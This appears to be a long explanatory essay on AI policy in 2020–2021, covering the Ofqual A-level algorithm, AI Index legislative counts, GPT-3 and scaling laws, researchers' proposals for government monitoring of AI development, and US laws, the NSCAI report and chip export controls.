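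In March 2020 the British government closed schools and cancelled the summer exams. In England the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way of awarding A-levels, the qualifications that determine which university most 18-year-olds can attend. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades were much higher than the results of earlier years. To keep standards steady, Ofqual used a formula to set most grades and relied on the teachers mainly for the ranking.

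For each grade in each subject at a school, the core of the formula was:

P = C + r(q − p)

P is the share of this year's class that should receive a given grade, and C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade. The variable q is the share that national statistics would predict for this year's pupils based on exams they took at 16, p is the same prediction for the earlier pupils, and r is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record.

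Suppose that 20 percent of a school's past chemistry pupils got an A. Pupils' earlier exam results predict As for 25 percent of this year's class and 22 percent of the past pupils, and the records are complete, so r is 1. The formula gives 20 + (25 − 22), or 23 percent. Ofqual would then give As to the top 23 percent of the class in the teachers' ranking, with some further adjustment to keep the national results in line.

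A teacher's opinion of a pupil's work therefore affected the grade only through the ranking. If nobody at the school had received the top grade in recent years, an outstanding pupil could get it only if the class as a whole had done better at 16 than earlier classes. For very small classes, where statistics are unreliable, Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead. Private schools had more small classes, so their pupils were more likely to keep their teachers' generous grades.

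Pupils received their results on 13 August. By Ofqual's figures, 39.1 percent of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed: 35.6 percent by one grade, 3.3 percent by two and 0.2 percent by three. Only 2.2 percent were higher. Universities withdrew offers, and pupils demonstrated outside the education ministry. On 17 August the government and Ofqual reversed the decision and gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

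Explaining an algorithm is evidently not enough if people reject the principle behind it. Ofqual had published a long technical account of its method, which was a statistical formula and involved no machine learning. People still thought it unfair to judge a pupil by the record of strangers who had attended the same school, and the route of appeal was unclear.

The Ofqual scandal fitted the existing picture of algorithmic harm very well, because a public body had made a decision about named individuals, with immediate effects, and everyone knew whom to blame. The White Paper had not mentioned education among its likely high-risk sectors, but the Commission's draft of April 2021 put systems that assess students on the high-risk list and defined AI broadly enough to include statistical methods. The timing is weak evidence of Ofqual's influence, since bias in automated assessment was already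 a familiar worry. A politician who had learned about algorithms from the exam results would have had no particular reason to ask about language models.

### Did AI fall off the agenda?

If the pandemic drew lawmakers' attention away from AI, they should have discussed AI less in 2020 and perhaps passed fewer laws on it. The usual evidence is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that counts mentions of AI terms in official documents.

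In the most quoted figure, Stanford HAI reported 506 mentions of AI in US congressional records for the 2019–2020 session, up from 149 in the 2017–2018 session. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI stayed on the agenda during the pandemic, because half of the later session took place before the pandemic began. Each mention is a document containing at least one AI term, and close to half of the 506 were reports by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members on whatever they may need to know.

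The AI Index found that mentions of AI and machine learning in the proceedings of the US Congress and the British Parliament rose again in 2020, while those in the Canadian Parliament fell. Stanford HAI tracked 55 American think tanks and other organisations and counted 273 policy papers on AI in 2020, the most in the four years it covered. The count fell 23 percent to 210 in 2021, but by that second year the pandemic should have been crowding out less work on AI.

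Lawmaking didn't slow down either. Members of the US Congress proposed 130 bills that mentioned AI in 2021, up from one in 2015. Congress passed three of them, or about 2 percent, and had also passed three in each of the previous three years. Stanford HAI counted 18 new laws that mentioned AI across 25 countries in 2021, up from one in 2016. Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States passed three each.

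Central banks are the one clear case of the pandemic crowding out AI. The AI Index tracked 16 of them and found that mentions of AI in their speeches, minutes and other publications peaked at 1,020 in 2019 and fell sharply in 2020. It attributed the fall to the pandemic, because the banks were writing mostly about the economic downturn. This is plausible, since supporting the economy was their job and AI was a side interest. Mentions of AI by health ministries may have fallen for the same reason, but nobody counted them.

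The strong version of the claim is wrong, at least for the American and British legislatures. A weaker version could still be right, because interest in AI was growing quickly before 2020 and might have grown faster without the pandemic. The pandemic may also have caused some of the growth, since papers on using AI to track infections count as papers on AI. Counting words can't separate these effects.

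### What a keyword count measures

Stanford HAI searched the websites of national legislatures for "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted every law with the phrase in its title or text. The count included a 2017 Canadian budget act that funded a national AI strategy, a Belgian decree on support for job seekers, and a French law on the environmental footprint of digital technology.

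The count of AI laws includes a British spending act from 2020 because one provision let Ofqual explore using AI to mark exams. The formula Ofqual applied to A-levels that summer isn't counted, because Parliament passed no law to create it and nobody had needed to call it artificial intelligence.

Counting by keyword can make AI look far more important than it was. Stanford HAI reported that a keyword search of the US defence budget request for 2022 found $10 billion of AI research. The Defense Department's own figure was $874 million. The keyword total may include the whole budget of a project that uses AI for only one component.

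The count can also err in the opposite direction, because large acts often contain many separate provisions on AI but each act counts only once. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) gives the annual US defence act as the main example. The act for the 2021 fiscal year contained the National AI Initiative Act, which was much more significant than most laws on the list. A note to *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), also from Our World in Data, adds that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

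Stanford HAI's decision to count only laws passed by national legislatures matters more for the history of 2021 than either error. It excluded the EU's AI law, which was still a draft and did not come from a country, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which came from government agencies. These were the year's two most ambitious regulatory projects. The total of 18 did include a law on the environmental footprint of computers.

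In the highlights of its 2022 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that American states had passed one in 50 of the AI bills proposed in 2021, but a few pages later the same edition gives 26 laws out of 131 bills, or one in five. The second figure is almost certainly right, because it includes the underlying counts and one in 50 matches the federal rate. Anyone who read only the highlights would have thought that states passed AI bills at the same rate as Congress, when their rate was nearly ten times as high.

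The figures also differ between editions. The Bertelsmann Foundation's *Which Countries are Regulating AI?* gives 134 federal bills for 2021 instead of 130, a minor difference, but some gaps are much larger. Stanford HAI's policy chapter for 2023, *Policy and Governance*, and the two later editions, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and *AI Index Report 2026*, do not form a continuous series with the earlier editions or with each other.

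| Count | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI mentions in US congressional records, 2019–20 | 486 in the AI Index for 2021 | 506 in Stanford HAI's 2022 edition |
| US federal AI bills proposed in 2023 | 181 in Stanford HAI's chapter for 2023 | 171 in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition |
| AI mentions in the world's legislatures in 2023 | 2,175 in Stanford HAI's chapter for 2023 | 1,557 in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition |
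| US federal AI laws since 2016 | 27 by 2024 in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition | 25 by 2025 in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition |

The last row covers an extra year but has two fewer laws because Stanford HAI changed its method, not because Congress repealed any. Stanford HAI began using data from Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules. It also cut the sample to the G20 countries, after using 25 countries in 2022 and 116 countries and territories in 2025. Russia had 20 AI laws in the 2025 edition but is among the countries with "very few, if any" in the 2026 edition.

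It is safest to compare years within a single edition and treat small differences as noise. The growth in American attention before 2021 is too large to be an artefact of this kind. The counts cannot establish the exact number of AI laws in the world in any year.

### The pandemic years beside later ones

American lawmakers were less active on AI in 2020 and 2021 than in recent years. Stanford HAI found that states passed fewer than ten AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024 and passed four, still a success rate of about 2 percent.

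If the pandemic was crowding out AI policy, attention should have recovered in 2022, as most countries lifted their restrictions and before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. The evidence for a recovery is mixed. By the Bertelsmann Foundation's count, the number of federal bills proposed fell to 88, but 2022 was the second year of a Congress, when members usually introduce fewer bills. The number passed rose from three to nine, and Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2023) put the success rate for that year at 10 percent. Some of those laws may have been unfinished business from the pandemic.

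The big increase in congressional hearings on AI came in 2023. By then anyone with an internet connection could talk to a general-purpose model, and members of Congress had constituents who did. In 2020 only customers approved by OpenAI could use GPT-3, so legislators could easily have missed it even without the pandemic.

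## GPT-3 and the proposals that governments monitor AI development

OpenAI built GPT-3 much as it had built GPT-2, by training a program to predict the next word, but on a far larger scale. People could get the new model to do a new task by describing it or giving a few examples. Over the next year and a half, a small group of researchers, some of them at the companies that built such models, told governments that they knew too little about this work and needed ways to monitor it. Few officials acted on the advice before ChatGPT was released.

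### A larger model and a new way to use it

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3's size as 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times that of the full GPT-2. The largest comparable model before it had 17 billion. They also estimated its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Their method amounts to a short formula:

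C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

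No government used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate in 2020 or 2021. The final version of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Training GPT-3 took about 1/32 of that amount.

GPT-3 also changed how people used language models. Developers usually had to train earlier models further on thousands of examples to get good results on a particular task. With GPT-3, a user could type a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and let the model continue the pattern, without changing its parameters. On a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one solved example, and 71.2 percent with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Brown and colleagues could not tell how much the model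 was learning a task from the prompt and how much it was recognising one from its training.

GPT-3 scored 88.6 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, compared with 70.7 percent for GPT-2. Parts of 164 of the 273 questions had appeared in GPT-3's training data, but it scored 86.2 percent on the others. But it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge.

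GPT-3 was even harder than GPT-2 to regulate under any law based on intended uses, because users chose the model's purpose when they wrote a prompt and could change it with the next one.

### Partly predictable progress

OpenAI had good reason to expect a larger model to be better. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reported how the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. The relation for compute has roughly this form:

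L = (k / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would reduce the loss by about 11 percent, provided the model and its data grew to match. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models and use the trend to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

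The curve predicts a model's loss better than it predicts what the model will be able to do. GPT-3 could do some three-digit arithmetic, which an official could not have predicted from a forecast of its loss. Scaling laws gave governments a reason to expect more capable models within a few years, but very little help in guessing which abilities would arrive first.

Other developers soon passed GPT-3's parameter count. Google announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one with 1.75 trillion in June. Both models used only some of their parameters for each word, so they were effectively less than ten times GPT-3's size. Huawei's 200-billion-parameter Chinese model, announced in April 2021, and Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model, announced that October, were more comparable to GPT-3. Breaking Defense's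 *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) quoted a researcher who said that "clones" of such models were already in circulation, in languages including Russian, Korean and French.

### OpenAI as its own regulator

OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters. It kept the model on its own computers and sold access through an API, an online service that receives text from a customer's program and returns a continuation. At the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the fees would help pay for its research, few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI could no longer do that with GPT-2 once it had released the full model.

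A customer's application had to pass a review by OpenAI's staff before it could go live. They asked whether they supported the use, how open-ended and risky it was, how the customer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. They were most wary of tools that let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt. A customer could reduce the risk by filtering the output, limiting its length and topics, or having a person check it. OpenAI ended access for uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns.

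Much of this resembles the Commission's plan for high-risk AI, which also included a check before launch and stricter treatment of riskier uses. But OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the applications and could change the rules or its decisions at any time. It also had a commercial interest in approving applications. Developers it rejected had no regulator to complain to, and the public had no right to see the results.

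OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020 for use in Microsoft's own products. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications used the model by March 2021, and it produced 4.5 billion words a day. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it supported and published a list of banned content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, politics, spam, deception and malware. The entry on politics covered any attempt to influence the political process, a limit on speech that the US government probably could not have imposed by law.

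OpenAI learned about misuse of its language models by selling access to them, and later reported that the misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. That is a good argument for monitoring how people use a model, but only OpenAI had the records. Its rules also applied only to its own customers. In June 2021 EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, published a 6-billion-parameter model that anyone could download and use without a review.

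### What researchers told governments

In April 2020, a few weeks before OpenAI described GPT-3, 59 authors from companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report on how outsiders could check what AI developers said about themselves. The report pointed out that ethics principles are not binding and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own. It said that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, standards and institutions behind them, and have little reason to rely on a manufacturer's publicity. It called for AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements specific enough for others to test against evidence.

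Their ten recommendations fell under three headings:

- Institutions: a task force on how to run and fund outside audits; exercises in which testers look for ways to misuse a system; rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws; and sharing of information about AI incidents.
- Software: standards for keeping records of safety-critical systems; research into how systems reach their outputs; and tools that protect privacy during training.
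- Hardware: more secure chips; a detailed measurement of the computing power used in at least one project; and public money for academics' computing, so that they could check what companies claimed.

The request for computing funding was the only recommendation addressed to governments alone. Most of the others relied on companies to act voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that checking companies' claims would not be enough without public oversight, but they left the design of that oversight to others.

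On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3 under rules that kept the speakers anonymous. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised the meeting. One participant compared the effect of scale to "a law of physics or thermodynamics". Another found GPT-3 "completely alien" and thought it was no longer dumb to ask whether a model had reached general intelligence. Others doubted that GPT-3 understood language at all.

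Participants estimated that a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, and they wanted the leaders to use that time to set norms. They also suggested legally requiring people to disclose when AI had written a text and giving academics more computing power. Some thought that companies such as OpenAI had no standing to decide for society which biases were acceptable. Bias was also hard to correct in a general model, because researchers usually assess it in the context of a particular use, and regulators would have the same difficulty with almost every other kind of harm.

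Participants at the meeting disagreed about disinformation. A sceptic noted that people had raised similar concerns about Photoshop, and that human writers might still be cheaper than a language model. Others expected automation to cost far less, and everyone agreed that the question should be studied. OpenAI's own findings tended to support the sceptic. Its staff had monitored forums where fraudsters and propagandists discussed their work, and had found few experiments with language models since the spring of 2019 and no successful use.

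Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3, which OpenAI let it use for free. CSET's May 2021 report, *Truth, Lies and Automation*, covered six tasks that propagandists commonly carry out. In most cases, a person wrote the prompts and picked or edited the results.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat a theme, such as climate change denial, in many short messages | Excelled with little human help |
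| Write a story that fits a worldview, starting from a headline | Did well, and more consistently after extra training |
| Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Did reasonably well in a small test |
| Invent material for a conspiracy theory | Imitated the style of QAnon easily; the effect on followers was unknown |
| Aim divisive messages at racial, religious or other groups | Produced credible messages within minutes, with stereotypes and racist language |
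| Change readers' opinions | Shifted survey answers on Afghanistan and China |

Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reported that the 1,171 Americans surveyed found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63 percent of the time. CSET reported that the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled among people who had read five messages against them. Breaking Defense reported a smaller effect, with readers 50 percent more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. Either effect would be large for five short messages. However, people had selected the messages, and the researchers did not know how long the change would last. The figures also do not show whether a human propagandist would have done worse.

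CSET advised governments to concentrate on fake accounts and the other channels that spread propaganda, because readers could seldom tell who or what had written it. The advice was sensible, but it included nothing for the developer to do. Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021) passed it on to civil servants within days. In October 2021, CSET, OpenAI and Stanford researchers held a workshop on possible countermeasures. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published the resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

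The Stanford study that introduced the term "foundation model", *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, made the best case for monitoring the developer. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) sums up the central argument, which is that one model can serve many tasks, so every product built on it inherits its defects. For 83 percent of 388 job titles, for example, GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with one for a woman. If a bank, a recruiter and a school each adapted a model with that bias, three regulators might each discover its effects in their own field, but none of them would have power over the company that could fix it at the source.

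### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The most detailed plan for governments appeared in August 2021 in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, by Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark, who had recently left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments kept being surprised by AI because they learned about it from occasional meetings with experts. They proposed that governments track AI with regular measurements, much as they use regular inflation figures to manage the economy.

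"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" defines measurement as collecting information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how often a face recognition system fails on women with dark skin. Monitoring is measuring repeatedly so that officials can see changes. The paper proposes that governments do both for systems already in use and for research that might lead to new ones.

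Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test commercial products already in use for bias, reliability in unfamiliar conditions and possible misuse. They wanted continuous results instead of occasional audits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already tested more than a hundred face recognition systems in 2019. Where no good test existed, governments would pay for one, such as a set of recordings to check whether speech recognition worked for regional accents.

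To monitor research, governments would track publications, scores on standard tests, and the data, money and computing power that went into new systems. They would also follow fields of special interest, such as medical diagnosis or software that attacks other software. Officials could use the results to enforce regulations, rank products, develop impact assessments, compare countries and direct research funding. The results could also give them early warning of powerful models. More computing power tended to make language models more capable of both good and harm, so officials who knew where developers were using large amounts of it could guess who would have the most powerful models next.

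Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects:

1. Find out whom AI datasets represent, and pay for data to fill the gaps.
2. Use publications and technical analysis to see where a country's research is strong or weak.
3. Hold competitions to measure progress in areas such as industrial robots or flaws in vision systems.
4. Fund better tests in commercially important fields.
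5. Track the use of AI for particular work tasks, to prepare for changes in jobs.
6. Keep a national record of harm caused by AI.
7. Count the AI systems in use, or the money spent on them, in each sector.
8. Monitor who controls the skilled people, computing power and data needed for AI, to learn whom governments would have to regulate.

The listed projects are mostly about applications, and only the last deals directly with the developers of the largest models. The authors expected a government to run the core of the work itself and hire outsiders for parts of it. They worried that it might otherwise set up a measurement office whose results no policymaker used.

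They also proposed that governments study only what was commercially available and learn no more than an ordinary customer could. In a footnote, they ruled out "privileged access to internal IP". As a partial exception, they allowed that companies might share confidential information about emerging security threats.

The limit made the plan cheap and hard for companies to oppose, and it may have seemed harmless in 2021, since OpenAI had published GPT-3's training compute in a table. But officials could not have tested a model before its release, and the early warning depended on developers continuing to publish such details, which they stopped doing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. A government that had followed the plan exactly would have lacked this information about what was then the world's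 most capable model.

### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that, if governments did not adopt such a scheme, some version of three things would happen over the coming years:

- Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that harmed others, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- Governments would fall further behind companies in what they knew, new systems would catch them unprepared, and they would make hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws.
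- Others would fill the gap in information, most likely bodies that companies funded and that measured what suited commercial interests.

Britain promised in September 2021 to monitor AI progress, and two years later it set up an institute to test advanced models. But no government adopted the whole scheme, so the predictions are worth testing.

The forecast that governments would be helpless was partly right. Neither the EU nor the United States had a law that required OpenAI to submit GPT-4 for testing before release. But Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to force ChatGPT offline there for about a month in spring 2023. The authority could act on personal data, but had no power over the model's capabilities. It is much harder to establish whether companies deliberately exploited the lack of monitoring.

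The gap in knowledge did widen. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024. She contrasts this with the early internet, which grew out of public research, so officials could see where it was heading. She adds that the companies do not fully understand their own models. If so, better access would have closed only part of the gap.

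It is less clear that the lawmaking was "hurried". ChatGPT plainly took most legislators by surprise, but Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, criticises the efforts that followed for coming too early. He thinks advocates used up goodwill and united their opponents by pressing for binding rules on dangers that had not yet appeared. He cites the failure of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. The efforts he considers successful are the government AI safety institutes, which built expertise without provoking much opposition. On this reading, Whittlestone and Clark were right about what governments needed, even if later laws failed for reasons other than the ones they gave.

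Private bodies did fill the gap, though commercial interests have not captured all of them. Stanford's centre for foundation models disclosed funding from Google and Microsoft, which it said was not directly related to its 2021 report. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create difficult mathematics problems for testing models. Governments and their critics now depend on such groups. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to support his claim that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

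Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to remain able to halt AI development if they decide to. They would have to locate AI chips, monitor data centres and check that nobody was carrying out a forbidden training run, which would require far more information than a customer can see. Compute alone would also become a worse guide to a model's ability over time. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match a five-year-old model with less than half a percent of the original compute.

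### Why so few officials acted

Lack of expertise can be only part of the explanation. The American agencies' thin plans for AI support it, but the US government employed people who tested hundreds of face recognition systems, and it could have asked them to look at language models. Researchers also offered help by publishing reports, briefing journalists and, after April 2021, writing to the European Commission about general models in its draft law.

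A better explanation for the timing is that the public hardly saw GPT-3. It produced 4.5 billion words a day, but they reached people inside other companies' products, and a legislator could not simply open it and ask a question. Even Dunhill, who was reporting on the CSET study, wrongly described it as "freely-available". Leicht dates the political opening to ChatGPT, which changed the presentation more than the technology. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3, and OpenAI had been selling similar models to developers for months.

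Meanwhile, officials were busy with harms that had already happened, such as wrongful arrests after a false face match, biased hiring tools and deepfakes. Whittlestone and Clark's own examples of policy problems were harms of this kind. An official with a small staff and real victims to help had a fair reason to leave GPT-3 for later, especially since OpenAI judged the threat from ordinary criminals "not immediate".

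Doubts about the technology made it easier for governments to put off monitoring it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in March 2021 that large language models combined words without understanding their meaning, and they warned about bias and energy use. Brown and colleagues themselves expected that scaling up pure prediction would eventually hit limits, and suggested adding human feedback and reinforcement learning, which developers later did. The doubts about GPT-3 were often correct, since it made foolish mistakes, but they were a poor reason not to measure the next model. Officials who did not know whom to believe would have benefited most from monitoring.

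## United States laws, commissions and agencies, late 2020 to 2021

While researchers were urging governments to monitor AI development, Congress passed its largest package of AI provisions up to that time. The new laws supported research, set up committees and dealt with the government's own use of AI. A national commission then urged the United States to move faster in its AI race with China, regulators reminded companies that existing laws applied to AI, and some cities restricted particular uses. These actions placed almost no requirements on companies that built large language models.

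### Four measures in a month

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on federal use of AI, on 3 December 2020. Congress had also enacted three laws on AI by 1 January 2021. The most important, the National AI Initiative Act, was part of the annual defence act, which Trump had vetoed over matters largely unrelated to AI, such as legal protection for online platforms. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021).

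The Initiative Act mostly assigns work to public officials. The U.S. Code's chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) requires the President to run a programme to keep the United States ahead in AI research and prepare its workforce. A White House office supports the work, a committee of agencies writes a strategic plan, and a panel of outside experts gives advice. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), a briefing for Congress, also lists a network of research institutes and a programme at the Department of Energy.

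The act also set up a task force to plan a shared pool of computing power and data for academics, who could rarely afford the computers needed for advanced AI. In Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Andrew Grotto, a former White House official, compared the plan to the large telescopes that astronomers share. Stanford had helped shape the provision, so its enthusiasm was to be expected. Congress provided no money for the pool at first, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024.

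Congress defined AI much as the OECD had, so the definition was again an awkward fit for text generators. The act refers most clearly to more general systems in its list of subjects for the outside experts, which includes "progress toward artificial general intelligence". The experts' first report was due by 1 January 2022, but the Commerce Department did not appoint them until that April. They published findings on AI safety in May 2024, according to NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) archive. Few people in Washington thought the subject urgent in 2021. Harris told Congress that current systems were narrow and that most analysts expected general AI to take a decade or longer.

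The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) covered federal agencies' own use of AI. No complete list of that use existed, though Harris cites a study of 142 agencies in which 64 had used or considered AI for a core function. The order required civilian agencies to prepare yearly inventories of their AI use and publish what they could. It set out nine principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and required agencies to fix or retire any system that conflicted with the order. It exempted defence and intelligence, research, and AI inside ordinary products such as word processors.

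A general model would have been hard to fit into this scheme. Agencies had to use AI in ways "consistent with the use cases for which that AI was trained", but OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word rather than for a specific agency use. Compliance was also poor at first. The Stanford researchers who had looked for agencies' regulatory plans found that about half of the agencies had published no inventory by late 2022. In December 2022, Congress required the inventories by law for five years, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section.

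The AI in Government Act created a centre to help agencies adopt AI at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. The Act's text, in AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) entry, gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 270 days to issue guidance on buying and using AI, including ways to find and reduce bias. OMB issued it in March 2024, two and a half years late.

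The U.S. Congress' *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), or IOGAN Act, concerned deepfakes. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fake material and another tries to detect it, so that both improve. The act directed the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support research on such material and to report to Congress on whether they could work with companies to detect it. Congress expected other techniques to appear, so it included in NIST's work any technologies that "synthesize or manipulate content". GPT-3 arguably met that description, but OpenAI had no duties under the act.

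None of the four measures placed a direct duty on a private developer.

| Measure | Whom it bound | How it could affect a developer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act | The President, the White House science office and several agencies | Research funding and voluntary standards | The Initiative runs until 1 January 2031 |
| AI in Government Act | OMB, the General Services Administration, the federal personnel office and agencies that use AI | Terms in federal contracts | OMB must keep updating its guidance; the centre's original five-year mandate ran to December 2025 |
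| IOGAN Act | The National Science Foundation and NIST | Research funding and voluntary standards | Still in the U.S. Code |
| Executive Order 13960 | Civilian agencies | Terms in federal contracts | The statutory inventories run until early 2028 |

Members of the same Congress had also proposed binding rules. One bill that Harris lists would have required federal officers to get a warrant before using face recognition for prolonged tracking, and another would have required companies to get consent before using it on customers. Neither passed. The first major federal law to restrict deepfakes directly, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, applies to people who publish intimate images without consent and to the platforms that host them.

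### The National Security Commission's report

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. On 1 March 2021 the commission published *The Final Report*, which its web page describes as a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era".

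The Commission argued that AI would bring military and economic power, that China was investing heavily in it, and that the leading country would influence how others used the technology. Defense One (2021) reported that Schmidt thought the United States was still ahead but that China was catching up. The Commission wanted federal spending on civilian AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's.

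Some of NSCAI's evidence was weak. Its *Technology Protection* chapter put the cost of Chinese theft of American technology at $300 billion to $600 billion a year. That figure came from one counter-intelligence official quoted in a newspaper, and it covered all technology, so it was a poor guide to China's gains in AI. Several commissioners also worked for companies that stood to gain from federal spending on computing, which is a reason to check their estimates, though it does not make them wrong about China.

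The Commission did not treat safety as an obstacle to winning. In NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* chapter, it argued that commanders would not use systems they could not trust, and that the usual tests were not good enough for software whose failures are hard to predict. It recommended:

- continuous testing at the Defense Department, with standards and measurements that NIST would keep up to date;
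- a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each important national security agency and branch of the armed services;
- audits, reviews of the most sensitive or high-risk systems, and a way for people to appeal if a system affected them.

These checks were for systems that national security agencies bought or built. The Commission also suggested labeling each system with the narrow task developers had designed and tested it for, and testing it again when someone used it in a different setting. This would work for a program that finds tanks in photographs, but it would be hard to apply to GPT-3, because almost any new prompt could count as a different setting.

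Civil liberties groups thought the Commission's advice on oversight did not go far enough. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomed the proposals for risk assessments and an independent auditor, but criticized the Commission for not proposing substantive limits on the use of AI to Congress. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021) reported the same objection. The Commission had proposed a task force that would recommend legislation later.

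It is hard to measure how much of the report the government adopted. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* reports that a former Commission spokesperson counted 19 of its recommendations in the 2021 defence act. That act became law two months before the final report, so Congress must have taken them from the Commission's earlier work. With Honor, an advocacy group, counted seven of the Commission's priorities in the next year's defence act, which it had lobbied for. The same act required reports to Congress on the recommendations for the Defense Department, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* entry.

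The recommendations that The Batch describes as adopted mostly concerned research, skills and military needs. Better testing came more slowly. In 2025, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft*, an outline of a possible standard for testing AI, still avoided prescribing particular methods because the field was changing so fast.

### Chips and training compute

The Commission's most influential advice was about chipmaking equipment. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied much of the advanced equipment. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story, described the plan for the three governments to refuse nearly all licences to export this equipment to China. For finished AI chips, the Commission proposed only controls and reporting rules to keep American chips from contributing to human rights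 abuses.

The Commerce Department had already tried a stronger method against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American suppliers had needed a licence to sell to Huawei since May 2019, but Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan. In May 2020 the department extended its "foreign direct product rule", which can apply American law to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC used American equipment, so it now needed a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. In August the department extended the rule to chips sold to Huawei that other companies had designed.

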